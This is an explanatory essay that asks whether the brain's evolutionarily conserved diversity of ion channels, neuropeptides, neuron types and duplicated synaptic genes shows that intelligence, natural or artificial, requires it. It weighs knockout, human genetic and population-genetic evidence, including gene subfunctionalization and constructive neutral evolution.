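# Does Evolution's Retention of Biological Diversity Show That Intelligence Needs It?

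## What the brain's diversity consists of, and the inference drawn from it

Brains contain thousands of kinds of neuron (nerve cell), hundreds of kinds of ion channel (a protein pore that lets charged atoms cross a cell's membrane, producing the neuron's electrical signals), and perhaps a hundred or more kinds of neuropeptide (a small protein-like molecule that neurons release to influence other cells). Many of these parts are old, and some ion channel genes go back to ancestors that had no nervous system. Retention means that a gene, molecule or cell type persists in a lineage over evolutionary time.

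Evolution has kept the brain's diverse parts for a long time, and some people take this as a sign that intelligence depends on that diversity. If they are right, engineers would have to copy the parts, or wait until neuroscientists understood them, before machines could match human thought. Whether they are right depends on why evolution kept the parts, which is hard to judge without some idea of what the parts do and how biologists count them.

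### How a neuron signals

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Each neuron has branching dendrites, which receive signals, and a long axon, which carries them away. At rest, the cell pumps sodium out and potassium in, and its inside sits at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, sodium channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in and the inside briefly turns positive. Within about a millisecond, the sodium channels shut, potassium channels open, potassium flows out and the voltage drops back. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels because each stretch of membrane sets off the next.

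When the spike reaches the end of the axon, it opens calcium channels. Calcium flows in and makes the cell release neurotransmitters into the gap before the next neuron. These bind to receptors on the far side, many of which are ion channels, and the cycle starts again. Glutamate is the main transmitter that excites the receiving cell, and GABA is the main one that inhibits it. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted the cells of the mouse brain into groups with similar gene activity and found that most groups of neurons release just one of those two.

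Other signals are slower and spread more widely. Dopamine, serotonin and a few similar molecules act as neuromodulators, which change how whole populations of neurons respond, over seconds to minutes. Most neurons that release them also release something else. Of the 20 groups of serotonin neurons that Yao and colleagues identified, 19 also release glutamate, GABA or both.

Neuropeptides mostly work in the same slow, diffuse way. A cell makes them by cutting up a longer protein, so a single gene can yield several peptides. Some, such as cholecystokinin, are found in a large share of neurons, while others, such as oxytocin, come from one or a few small groups. About 79% of the groups in the mouse atlas use at least one neuropeptide gene, often several in combination.

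Channels vary because the mix of channels in a neuron's membrane largely determines how it fires. If two neurons have different potassium channels, the same input can make one fire steadily until the input ends and the other fire a short burst and then stop.

### How many channels and peptides there are

The number of human ion channels depends on how a channel is defined. *Identification and classification of ion channels across the tree of life* (Taujale, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 419 proteins, of which 343 contain a pore and 76 are auxiliary proteins that attach to pore-forming proteins and alter their behaviour. Earlier lists ranged from about 230 to 344. The 419 include aquaporin-1, which conducts water and would be excluded under a stricter definition.

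The largest group of channels, with 186 members, opens in response to voltage, and 82 channels open when a molecule binds to them. When channels are grouped by the ion they carry, potassium channels are the most varied family. Between 70 and 80 human genes code for their pore-forming parts, and roughly 40 of those genes are for channels that respond to voltage.

These counts cover the whole body. Channels also help muscles contract and glands secrete, and a faulty one causes cystic fibrosis. Taujale and colleagues matched the human channels to more than 48,000 counterparts in other organisms, including fungi, bacteria and archaea. Channel genes therefore persist in many organisms that have no neurons, so the age of a channel family alone is not evidence that the family is involved in thinking.

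Neuropeptide totals are less certain. "A hundred or more" is a reasonable round figure for a mammal, but the total depends on whether one counts genes or the peptides cut from their products. Yao and colleagues looked only at dozens of the main genes.

### How atlases define a neuron type

Biologists have classified neurons since Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew them under the microscope, for most of that time by shape, connections, electrical behaviour and a few marker proteins. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review preprint, describes how well this worked in the retina, where researchers found dozens of types with distinct functions. Richard Masland extrapolated from the retina and guessed that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types.

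The recent atlases are based on gene activity instead. A cell that is using a gene makes RNA copies of it, and sequencing machines can now read the RNA of millions of cells one at a time. Yao and colleagues took apart brain tissue from 317 mice, profiled about 7 million cells and kept the about 4 million that passed quality checks. They represented each cell as a list of numbers, one per gene. Software then linked each cell to those with the most similar lists, divided the network into densely linked clusters, and repeated the procedure inside each cluster until no further split passed a test.

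The number of types depends on that test. Two clusters counted as separate only if their difference scored above 150 points, and no single gene could contribute more than 20, so at least eight genes had to differ. To qualify, a gene had to be active in around half the cells of one cluster (40% or 50%, depending on the chemistry) and less than a third as common in the other. There is no biological reason for the minimum to be eight. For a few groups that looked too mixed, including some neurons of the hindbrain, the team lowered the threshold to 80 points, which four or five genes can meet, and got finer clusters. A threshold of 300 points everywhere would have given fewer types from the same cells.

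Yao and colleagues ended up with 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal, but they write that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type". When they held back some cells and had a program reassign them, it put about 87% in the right cluster and 98% in the right subclass, which is a coarser grouping.

Later work changed the number of clusters again. The Allen Institute's *Whole mouse brain consensus* (2025) merged this atlas with one from the Broad Institute, which had 5,030 clusters, and applied the same clustering strategy to the combined data. This produced 6,721 clusters, about a quarter more than in the first atlas, although the mouse brain had not changed.

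The standard survey of cell types in the human brain is *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti, Hodge and colleagues, 2023). The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists its totals as 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and either figure could be taken as the number of cell types. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) used the larger one. The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed* also reported that the wider project found more than 3,000 types, including cells other than neurons.

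| Atlas | Material | Coarser levels | Finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, Yao and colleagues | about 4.0 million cells | 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes | 5,322 clusters |
| Mouse consensus, Allen Institute | about 7.7 million cells and nuclei | 43 classes, 414 subclasses, 1,386 supertypes | 6,721 clusters |
| Human, Siletti and colleagues | over 3 million nuclei from three donors | 461 clusters | 3,313 subclusters |

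These rows don't show that a mouse has more kinds of brain cell than a person, because the human survey used different material, a different procedure and only three brains. Cell types are also spread very unevenly within a brain, with most outside the cortex.

Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* that brain cells can equally be sorted by gene activity, shape or electrical behaviour, and that earlier density atlases did not combine the three. "Thousands of neuron types" is a fair summary of a mammalian brain at the finest level that current methods resolve, but it does not mean that biologists have found thousands of parts with separate jobs.

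### The inference, step by step

The popular version is short. Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, relays the view that evolution "found the best way to create intelligence" and that AI researchers are now rediscovering it. Spelled out for a particular part, such as a channel, a peptide or a cell type, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Evolution kept the part for a very long time.
2. Natural selection removes what is useless.
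3. So the part does something for the animal.
4. So cognition needs the part.
5. So artificial intelligence needs it too.

Each step claims more than the one before, as one example shows. Mammals have neurons in the medulla, at the base of the brain, that control swallowing. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, this circuit activates dozens of head muscles in a precise order and adjusts to breathing so that food stays out of the airway.

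These cells have existed for a long time, which is an observation that holds whatever they do. Step 2 adds a theory about every gene and cell in every lineage, and that theory needs some correction. Selection removes harmful mutations, a process called purifying selection, but it doesn't target useless genes for deletion. If losing a gene does no harm, selection doesn't protect it, so it gathers mutations and eventually stops working. A gene that has stayed intact for hundreds of millions of years has therefore very probably had a function, but one that has lasted a shorter time may just not have decayed yet.

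Step 3 is true of the swallowing neurons, which benefit the animal because it would choke or starve if it could not swallow. But the benefit does not lie in thinking, as Step 4 requires. People who lose the ability to swallow after a stroke in the medulla can live on tube feeding, and they still remember and reason. Step 5 extends the claim to every machine anyone might build, including computers, which do not need to swallow.

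Swallowing is an easy case. The argument gets further with sodium channels. Blocking them throughout a brain stops its neurons from firing spikes, so cognition in that brain certainly needs them. But step 5 remains open, because a chip transmits signals without sodium.

Neuron types raise an earlier difficulty, at step 1. A cluster in a mouse atlas describes one species at one moment, so showing that evolution kept a type requires finding its counterpart in other species. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia 'parts'* (2026) reports on an atlas that compares species in this way for the basal ganglia, a set of deep structures involved in movement and habit. The researchers sorted 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets into 61 consensus groups. Groups that hold across three primates can support step 1, but the 5,322 mouse clusters can't do so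 on their own.

### Three senses of "needed"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "needed", which changes meaning between steps 3, 4 and 5. From here on it has one of three senses, always spelled out:

- A part is needed by the animal if, without it, the animal survives or reproduces less well.
- A part is needed by that brain for cognition if, without it, that kind of brain learns, remembers or reasons worse.
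- A part is needed by any intelligent system if no system, living or artificial, could be intelligent without the part or something that does its job.

The swallowing neurons are needed only by the animal, whereas sodium channels are also needed by its brain for cognition. Whether any intelligent system needs sodium channels depends on the last few words of the definition. If their job is to get a signal quickly from one place to another, then probably every intelligent system needs that job done, and every computer already does it. A part that is needed in the strongest sense is therefore an obstacle to AI only if engineers have not managed to do its job by other means. The description of the job also matters, because one as vague as "makes the network flexible" would let almost anything count as a substitute.

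Researchers who want more biology in AI often have this weaker claim in mind. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine in April 2025 that adding biological detail would play a huge role in enabling artificial networks to reason as a human brain does. He also said that the approach requires no chemistry, because one can turn the idea of a molecule into an equivalent piece of an algorithm, and that too much detail takes too much computing power. His team had reported in preliminary work that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates, which is evidence that one kind of diversity helps but doesn't show that a network without it must fail.

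### The answers on offer

There are several competing explanations for why evolution kept the brain's diversity, and each may be right about some parts and wrong about others. The most direct is that the mind needs it, so an animal with fewer kinds of channel, peptide or neuron would think less well. Another is that many parts survived through history and chance, because selection was too weak to remove them or because other parts had come to depend on them. The variety may also keep neurons working as conditions change, or let the brain run on about 20 watts. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, most neuron types serve innate drives and reflexes such as hunger, thirst and swallowing. Even a part that brains need may be replaceable in machines. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* supports this possibility with the success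 of transformers, the network design behind current language models, which resembles a brain very little.

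## The case that evolution kept these parts because the mind needs them

People who think evolution kept the brain's old parts because the mind needs them usually start from conservation, a measure of how little a gene has changed since two species diverged.

### Genes that have barely changed

Comparing species shows the effect of purifying selection. Mice and humans, whose lineages split roughly 90 million years ago, now match at only about two in three positions in DNA that it does not protect. The four Dlg genes, by contrast, have changed little. They code for scaffold proteins, which hold receptors and other molecules in place at synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to the next). The human and mouse versions are more than 95% similar, according to Grant (2016), *The molecular evolution of the vertebrate behavioural repertoire*.

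Synaptic genes in general show the same pattern. According to the review *Decoding Synaptic Diversity*, they are exceptionally well conserved and less tolerant of disabling mutations than other genes. When geneticists sequence many people's DNA, they find fewer disabled copies of these genes than chance would predict.

Conservation alone shows only that the animal needs these genes, not what they do for it. Grant himself points out that all the main processes at a synapse first evolved in single-celled organisms. Emes and colleagues compared species in *Evolutionary expansion and anatomical specialization of synapse proteome complexity* (2008) and found that yeast uses its versions of the proteins for basic jobs such as regulating protein production. Like the channel genes of bacteria, these genes have survived in an organism without neurons.

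### Grant's theory of the vertebrate synapse

Seth Grant, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, makes a more specific argument about proteins that appeared only with the vertebrates. About 550 million years ago, the whole genome of an early vertebrate ancestor duplicated twice, so that one gene could become four copies, called paralogs. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno had proposed that new functions arise this way, because a spare copy can change while the original still does the old job. Grant argues that this happened to the copies of synaptic genes, which diverged over the next 50 to 150 million years before selection kept them nearly unchanged.

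Fruit flies have the same classes of synaptic protein as mice but fewer members of each class. Grant thinks this difference matters a great deal because the number of possible combinations multiplies as members are added. For example, a cell might assemble a receptor from four subunits, each with its own gene. Two rounds of duplication turn the four genes into 16, and if any version of each subunit fits, the cell can build 256 different receptors instead of one.

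Grant summarises the theory as "vertebrate behavioural complexity is a product of synapse proteome complexity", where the proteome is the full set of proteins. He considers brain size secondary because the gene duplications came before most of the growth and specialisation of vertebrate brains. According to Brain Science Podcast's *Surprising Discoveries about Synapse Evolution with Seth Grant*, he proposes that growing brains used the new proteins to make new kinds of neuron in new regions. If he is right, much of the variety in the cell atlases comes from these duplicated genes.

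The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Origin of intelligence, mental illness linked to ancient genetic accident* (Medical Xpress, 2012), was bolder. In it, the researchers trace human intelligence to an increase in the number of brain genes, and Grant says that "the price of higher intelligence and more complex behaviours is more mental illness".

### Mice without one of the Dlg genes

The main test came in 2013, when Grant's colleague Jess Nithianantharajah and others bred four lines of mice, each with a mutation in a different Dlg gene. Losing any one of the four copies should have had much the same effect, or none, if they all still did the same job, but each line should have been impaired in a different way if each copy had taken on its own job.

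The mice touched images on a screen with their noses and got food for correct choices. The tests covered simple conditioning, telling two images apart and then unlearning the rule when the researchers swapped the rewarded image, remembering which object belonged in which place, giving up a response that no longer earned food (extinction), and spotting a brief flash in one of five windows. Together the tests gave 12 measures. Each group had about 10 to 15 mice, all male, according to the systematic review *Touchscreen and Translational Cognition*.

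| Gene (protein) | Mice tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dlg1 (SAP97) | One working copy, because mice with none do not survive | No change on any measure |
| Dlg2 (PSD93) | No working copy | Normal simple learning; worse at complex learning, extinction and parts of attention |
| Dlg3 (SAP102) | No working copy | Normal simple learning; changed complex learning; better at extinction and parts of attention |
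| Dlg4 (PSD95) | No working copy | Poor at the simplest learning; unable to learn any of the complex tasks |

The four profiles differ, as the theory predicts. Grant thinks Dlg4 kept the ancestral role in simple learning, while Dlg2 and Dlg3 acquired new roles in complex cognition and now have opposing effects, which lets the brain tune its responses more finely. Another gene family gives him some support. *Diversification of behavior and postsynaptic properties by netrin-G presynaptic adhesion family proteins* reports that two related adhesion proteins, also specific to vertebrates, affect different behaviours through different circuits.

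The four results do not equally support the claim that the mind needs these parts. The Dlg4 result is strong evidence, since mice without PSD95 hardly learn. The Dlg1 result shows only that the animal needs the gene, because no mouse without it lived to be tested. The Dlg3 result seems to count against the claim. In the 2013 study, as described in *Psychopathology and cognitive performance in individuals with membrane-associated guanylate kinase mutations* (Baker, Scerif and colleagues, 2015), mice without the gene learned faster than normal mice when choosing between two images and had sharper attention in the five-window test. Grant's theory can easily account for this, because it predicts that each gene *regulates* some part of behaviour, and a change in either direction counts as regulation. But a mouse that learns faster without a gene did not need it for that kind of learning.

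This doesn't mean Dlg3 is dispensable, though. An earlier study had found that mice without it were worse at spatial learning under some conditions, and men with DLG3 mutations have intellectual disability. Baker and colleagues tested eight males with mutations in DLG3 or a related gene, PAK3, whose IQs ran from 40 to 73. On simple computer games where they had to press a button for a target, they missed fewer targets than nine males of similar IQ whose disability had other genetic causes. That doesn't mean they did better than people without an intellectual disability. So the loss of this gene can help with one narrow task while doing broad harm, which a battery of 12 measures can miss.

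*Enhanced cognition and dysregulated hippocampal synaptic physiology in mice* (2018) reports that mice with one working copy of Dlg4 instead of two beat normal mice on touchscreen tests of telling images apart, switching when the rule reversed, and matching objects to places. Mice need some PSD95, the protein Dlg4 encodes, to learn, but the normal amount evidently doesn't give the best scores on these tasks. Selection may have settled on that amount because of something else the protein does.

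### What the duplicated genes changed

Tomás Ryan, Grant and others took a cleverer approach with a second gene family. The NMDA receptor helps synapses to strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together. Its subunits include two paralogs, GluN2A and GluN2B, whose outer parts are alike but whose tails inside the cell share only 29% of their sequence. The team made "swap mice", in which each subunit carried the other's tail. The swap should change behaviours that depend on something one tail acquired after the duplication, but not those that depend on something both tails still have in common.

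Five of the eight behaviours changed: locomotor activity, impulsivity, anxiety, motor coordination and perceptual learning. Motor learning, associative learning and reversal learning did not depend on where each tail was. Three of the four kinds of learning thus appear to rest on sequence that existed before the genes duplicated. Ryan and his colleagues suggested that early vertebrates gained mostly from finer control of emotion and motivation, which fits poorly with the press release. The experiment supports the view that duplication enriched behaviour, but most of the observed enrichment was in temperament and movement, where a richer repertoire may help an animal survive without making it better at reasoning.

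Two families are a small sample, and researchers chose them because they already looked important for cognition. Komiyama, van de Lagemaat and colleagues (2018) studied a much wider range of genes in *Synaptic combinatorial molecular mechanisms generate repertoires of innate and learned behavior*. They tested 55 lines of mice with mutations in 51 genes for postsynaptic proteins (those on the receiving side of the synapse), 2,770 animals in all, on eight innate and eight learned behaviours. Each line had 10 to 20 mutants and as many normal mice.

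Fifty of the lines had lost one or both working copies of a gene, which gives 800 possible effects across the behaviours tested. Komiyama and colleagues found 162, or about 20%. Chance alone would yield up to 40 at their threshold, so the real share is nearer 15%, though groups of this size would also miss small effects. Every behaviour changed in at least a few lines, and most of the genes that had an effect changed more than one behaviour. Only three of the 50 lines showed a change in learned fear of a sound that had been paired with a shock.

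The direction of the mutations' effects is the most useful result for this case. Mutations fairly often increased innate behaviours such as activity and fairly often decreased them, but 57 of the 64 effects on learned behaviours went in the more common direction for that behaviour, which was usually down. Komiyama and colleagues infer that evolution has brought learning close to its maximum, so almost any change makes it worse. One would expect this pattern if selection had shaped these proteins partly for learning. However, mice with half the usual PSD95 are an exception, at least on touchscreens, and the mutations had more effects on innate behaviours in total, 98 against 64.

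Knockouts also can't show how well a vertebrate might think if its ancestors had never had the extra gene copies. A mouse without Dlg2 has a brain adapted to four Dlg genes that developed with only three, so it isn't equivalent to an animal from before the duplications. Grant suggests putting invertebrate versions of the genes into mice, which would come closer, but the result would still be about mice. These experiments can show that a mouse brain needs a protein for cognition, as they do for PSD95, but they don't measure what another kind of system would need.

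### Four people with DLG2 deletions

Grant's group also tested people who have a copy of DLG2 with a piece missing. Such copies are rare. Geneticists had found four unrelated carriers among 1,115 Scottish patients with schizophrenia and none among 978 controls. In the 2013 study, four carriers made more errors than healthy people on tests of learning and flexibility and were less accurate on a test of sustained attention. The Dlg2 mice had shown similar problems, but on different tests.

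Nithianantharajah, McKechanie and colleagues (2015), in *Bridging the translational divide*, removed that difference by giving people the mouse version of one task on a tablet. The screen showed two of three objects, and the right choice was the one in its own place (flower on the left, plane in the centre, spider on the right). People got almost no instructions, only a message telling them whether each choice was correct. Mice had 36 trials a day for 50 days, and people had 72 trials in total. Normal mice and the 30 human controls improved. The Dlg2 mice and the four carriers stayed at about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

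| Carrier | Age | Diagnosis | Estimated IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | Schizophrenia | 105 |
| 2 | 28 | Schizophrenia | Severe learning disability |
| 3 | 61 | Schizophrenia | 105 |
| 4 | 24 | None | 105 |

The controls' average IQ was about 110, and their results on the task did not depend on IQ. So three people with an ordinary estimated IQ failed to learn a rule that the controls learned, which supports the theory. If the result is reliable, human brains need two intact copies of DLG2 to learn rules like this at the usual rate.

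The result is fragile, though. Three of the four carriers had schizophrenia, which often impairs learning whatever its cause. Carriers 1, 2 and 4 are a mother and two daughters, who share many other genes. Carrier 1 was older than any of the controls. The daughter without a diagnosis is the most informative of the four, since Nithianantharajah and colleagues report that she performed like the other carriers, but she is one person. The IQ figures also need some care, because the researchers estimated them with the National Adult Reading Test, in which people read aloud words with irregular spellings. The test is a reasonable guide to general ability, but people often keep this reading skill after an illness has damaged their reasoning.

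The mice are also not an exact model of the carriers, since they lacked both copies of the gene and the carriers had lost part of one. Griesius, Waldron and colleagues (2023), in *A mild impairment in reversal learning in a bowl‐digging substrate deterministic task*, studied rats with one working copy, which match the carriers better. In one version of a food-digging task, 12 such rats took longer than 12 normal rats to adapt when the rule reversed (p = 0.042). The researchers found no deficit on three other versions of that task, or on touchscreen learning, object memory or working memory. They acknowledge that the one positive result may be due to chance, given how many tests they ran.

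Taken at face value, the DLG2 evidence shows that a brain can lose half of a conserved synaptic gene, learn one thing badly and still reach a normal estimated IQ. The gene therefore meets the definition of a part that the brain needs for cognition, but only for a narrow range of abilities.

### Disorders that follow from one faulty gene

Medical genetics offers far more cases, some much more severe. SCN1A codes for a sodium channel that matters most in inhibitory neurons. A child with one disabled copy typically has Dravet syndrome, in which the inhibitory cells fire too weakly, seizures start in the first year, and development falls behind afterwards. Mutations in SCN2A, the gene for another sodium channel, tend to cause seizures in the first months of life if they increase the current, and autism and intellectual disability if they reduce it. GRIN2B codes for the GluN2B subunit of the NMDA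 receptor, and SYNGAP1 codes for a signalling protein that works alongside PSD95. Losing one copy of either gene commonly causes intellectual disability, and losing one copy of SYNGAP1 often causes epilepsy as well.

Sorokina, Dominic and colleagues (2025), in *SynaptopathyDB integrates synaptic proteomes, genetic and phenotypic data*, started from 3,437 proteins that at least five separate studies had found at mammalian synapses. Mutations in the genes for 954 of them (28%) are linked to 1,266 diseases of the nervous system. Losing any one of hundreds of these proteins, or in some cases half the normal amount of it, makes people ill. This is probably the best argument against the view that the brain's molecular variety is mostly decoration.

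Their minds very likely do need some of these genes, because the proteins they code for work at the synapses that change when a person learns. But some disease mutations do more than remove a working part. KCNQ2 codes for a subunit of a potassium channel that restrains repeated firing. Mutations that disable one copy of the gene usually cause seizures in newborns that stop within months, and most of these children then develop normally. The severe form, with lasting disability, tends to come from mutations that produce a defective subunit. Each channel contains four subunits, so defective ones get into many channels and impair them, which does more damage than having fewer subunits.

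Intellectual disability can also result from faults outside the machinery of thinking. In phenylketonuria, the faulty gene codes for a liver enzyme. Without the enzyme, an amino acid from food builds up in the blood and harms the growing brain, and a special diet from birth prevents most of the damage. Baker and colleagues mention more than 1,000 genes linked to intellectual disability, whose roles range from metabolism to the disposal of old proteins. So cognition may need a part only because it keeps the brain healthy, as a clean blood supply does.

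Of the 3,437 synaptic proteins, 64% have no known disease variant. Sorokina and colleagues expect that many of the genes for these proteins will turn out to cause disease, although the rate of new discoveries has fallen steadily since 2017. Some of the genes may be so vital that an embryo without them dies, and others may matter too little for a doctor to notice their loss.

### One type, one job in the retina

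The evidence so far concerns molecules. For neuron types, the best evidence comes from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers have been able to match many types of retinal neuron to specific computations because they can control exactly what light falls on the tissue and record everything it sends out. The mouse retina has more than 40 types of ganglion cell, the cells whose axons form the optic nerve. Cells of a typical type are spread across the whole retina, so that type sends the brain its own version of the entire image.

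Some ganglion cells fire when something moves in one direction and stay almost silent when it moves the other way. The selectivity comes mostly from another cell type, the starburst amacrine cell. Each branch of a starburst cell releases the inhibitory transmitter GABA most strongly when an image moves along it from the cell body towards the tip. A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion gets its inhibition mainly from branches that point left. Leftward motion therefore triggers strong inhibition and silences the cell, while rightward motion triggers little and lets it fire. When researchers killed the starburst cells in mice, the ganglion cells responded to all directions alike, and the animals' eyes no longer followed a moving scene.

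This is one of the clearest cases in biology of a cell type that is useful because it does one computation. If the rest of the brain worked the same way, its thousands of cell types would do thousands of different computations. But the retina has an unusual problem, because more than 100 million light-sensitive cells in a human eye have to send their information through an optic nerve of about a million fibres. Sorting the image into features such as motion, edges and colour before sending it is a sensible way to handle this limit, and the retina does the sorting with circuits that learn very little. The cortex has to handle tasks that no ancestor faced, and researchers have found far fewer clear matches there between a cell type and a computation.

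Other retinal cell types mainly serve purposes besides seeing. One group of ganglion cells contains its own light-sensitive pigment and sets the body clock and the width of the pupil. Mice without these cells can still find their way by sight, but their daily rhythm drifts out of step with day and night. The mind can also do without the types that serve vision. People whose retinas have never worked learn languages, do mathematics and hold jobs, so although they lack a sense, the rest of their thinking doesn't need any of the retina's cell types.

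## The case that history and chance kept many of them

Mutations that disable single genes show what today's brains depend on, but little about how that dependence began. A brain can come to rely on a part that never improved it. Evolutionary biologists have worked out several ways this can happen and reproduced some of the steps in the laboratory with reconstructed ancient proteins.

### How little benefit keeps a gene

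In every generation, mutations disable a few copies of each gene. Most of the broken copies soon die out, but now and then one spreads by chance until every member of the species carries it. Geneticists call that outcome fixation, and they call the chance changes in frequency genetic drift. If the gene was useless, luck alone decides. If it was useful, selection makes fixation rarer, by an amount that depends on two quantities:

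- The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional change in an animal's expected number of offspring that one copy of the mutation causes. It is negative when the mutation does harm.
- The effective population size, N, is the size of an idealised population in which chance would change gene frequencies as strongly as in the real one. It is usually far smaller than the number of animals alive.

With S = 4Ns, a mutation reaches fixation at

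S / (1 − e^(−S))

times the rate of a mutation that has no effect at all. When S is close to zero, this is close to 1, and a species loses a slightly useful gene almost as readily as a useless one.

If each lost copy of a gene lowers fitness by one part in ten thousand (s = −0.0001), an animal missing one copy leaves, on average, 9,999 offspring for every 10,000 left by an animal missing none. The last column of the table assumes one disabling mutation per million gene copies per generation, the example rate used in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999).

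| Effective population size | S | Rate of loss, relative to a useless gene | Average time until the species loses the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.4 | 81% | 1.2 million generations |
| 10,000 | −4 | 7% | 13 million generations |
| 100,000 | −40 | practically zero | practically never |

The formula assumes that an animal's two copies of a gene contribute equally, so that losing one lowers fitness by s and losing both lowers it by 2s. But for many genes, one working copy is nearly enough. For those genes, selection barely acts on a broken copy while it is rare, because almost every carrier also has a working one. If losing one copy had no effect on fitness and losing both lowered it by 0.02%, a population of 10,000 would fix the loss at about 12% of the neutral rate instead of 7%.

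The usual long-term estimate of N for humans is around 10,000. In a population that always stayed that small, a gene with a benefit of one part in ten thousand would not last for hundreds of millions of years. But most of our ancestors probably lived in larger populations. With N at 100,000, a benefit of about one part in 60,000 per copy is enough to keep the expected number of losses over 100 million generations below one. This is the benefit after subtracting the burden on the animal of copying and using the gene.

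The benefit that has kept an old gene intact may be too slight for any laboratory to measure in mice, especially with groups the size of those in Komiyama's survey of synaptic genes. It may also lie in the gut or the kidney as easily as in the brain.

### Two genes doing one gene's work

The duplicated genes at the centre of Grant's theory had no separate benefit at first, because each new copy did the same work as the original. Mutations usually ruin such a copy within a few million generations. Ohno argued that a copy survives only in the rare cases where it gains a useful new function first. If that were the full explanation, most surviving duplicates would have been kept because they gained a new function.

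Force and colleagues noticed that too many duplicate genes survive for this to be right. Fish lineages whose genomes doubled 50 to 100 million years ago still have 30 to 75% of their duplicates working. The clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* has kept about half of its duplicates for 30 million years. Useful new functions should arise much less often than that, and the researchers knew of no convincing evidence that most of the surviving copies had acquired one.

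Their alternative depends on how genes work. Besides the stretch that codes for a protein, a gene usually has several regulatory regions, which act as switches that turn it on in particular tissues. Suppose an ancestral gene is active in the hippocampus and the cerebellum, with a switch for each:

1. The genome duplicates, and the animal now has copies A and B, both active in both regions.
2. A mutation breaks A's cerebellum switch. This does no harm, because B still works in the cerebellum, and the mutation drifts to fixation.
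3. A mutation breaks B's hippocampus switch. This does no harm either, because A still works in the hippocampus.
4. A is now the only copy active in the hippocampus and B the only one active in the cerebellum. Losing either would harm the animal, so purifying selection protects both.

Two harmful mutations, each hidden by the spare copy of the gene, made both copies indispensable. The animal now needs two genes where one used to be enough, although its brain can do nothing new.

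The odds of this can be calculated for a gene with two switches, assuming that one working version is enough for each region and that each switch mutates as often as the coding stretch. The first mutation to reach fixation must hit a switch, which has a 2 in 3 chance, because a hit on the coding stretch would kill the copy. If it breaks A's cerebellum switch, three further losses are harmless: A's coding stretch, A's hippocampus switch and B's hippocampus switch. Only the loss of B's hippocampus switch preserves both copies, and the chance that it comes first is 1 in 3. Multiplying the two chances gives 2 in 9, or about 22%.

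A switch is often a smaller target for mutation than a coding stretch. If each switch mutates at 30% of the coding rate, the chance that both copies survive by dividing the switches between them falls to 7% for a gene with two switches, but is 30% for a gene with five. Force and colleagues estimate that a gene whose switches each mutate once in ten million years would complete the division within 12.5 million years on average, even if it had only a few switches. That is a short time compared with the roughly 500 million years since the early vertebrate duplications.

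Force and colleagues' own work on zebrafish offers a possible example. Mice and chickens have a gene, En1, that is active both in the buds that become forelimbs and in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Zebrafish have two copies, one active in the fin buds and the other in the neurons, as expected if each had lost half of an ancestral pattern. Force and colleagues call the data consistent with their model and note that a definitive test would have to identify the switches themselves. In *Comparative genomics using Fugu reveals insights into regulatory subfunctionalization*, Woolfe and Elgar (2007) compared over 800 conserved stretches of non-coding DNA near duplicated fish genes and found a pattern of losses that fits a division of labour between the copies.

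An experiment on mice went further and reversed the division of labour between two related genes, Hoxa1 and Hoxb1, which help to lay out neighbouring segments of the embryo's hindbrain. As *The limits of subfunctionalization* describes, Tvrdik and Capecchi rebuilt a hypothetical ancestral gene by inserting a switch from Hoxb1 into Hoxa1. The combined gene could do the work of both. A modern mouse needs both genes only because each lacks something the other has.

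The model doesn't fit every gene family. Mammals have many extra copies of ribosomal protein genes, made when cells copy RNA back into DNA. *Tempo and Mode of Gene Duplication in Mammalian Ribosomal Protein Evolution* concludes that a division of labour is improbable there, because these copies arrive without their regulatory sequences and their coding sequences show strong purifying selection instead of decay.

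Division of labour could also explain the results of the Dlg experiments. Mice without Dlg2 had different problems from mice without Dlg4, and Grant took this as a sign that the copies had acquired new roles. But if a single ancestral gene had supported simple learning, complex learning and attention, and its copies had divided these functions among them, knocking out the copies one at a time would also produce different problems. Both accounts predict the differences found in the knockouts.

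### How parts become locked in

Duplicates are one case of a more general process, which the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described in 1999 and named constructive neutral evolution. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) set out its steps in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*. It begins with an excess capacity, something the cell can do but doesn't need. For example, protein B might happen to stick to protein A and hold it in shape, although A folds well alone. A mutation that makes A unstable would normally be harmful, but with B present it does no harm and can spread by chance through the whole population. From then on A cannot work without B, and purifying selection removes any mutation that disables B.

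This kind of lock-in tends to go one way. Mutations that weaken a protein are much more common than mutations that repair one, so A is likely to collect further defects that B compensates for, and each makes A less likely to regain its independence. Michael Gray, W. Ford Doolittle and their colleagues compared the process to a ratchet and called the result "irremediable complexity".

RNA editing may have arisen this way in kinetoplastids, a group of single-celled organisms that includes the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. Many of their mitochondrial genes have letters missing. The cell copies these genes into RNA and then inserts the missing letters into the copies, using dozens of proteins and a large set of guide molecules. The results are ordinary mitochondrial proteins that other organisms make without editing. On the neutral account, a rudimentary editing system came first and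 made small deletions harmless. Deletions then accumulated until the cell could not survive without editing.

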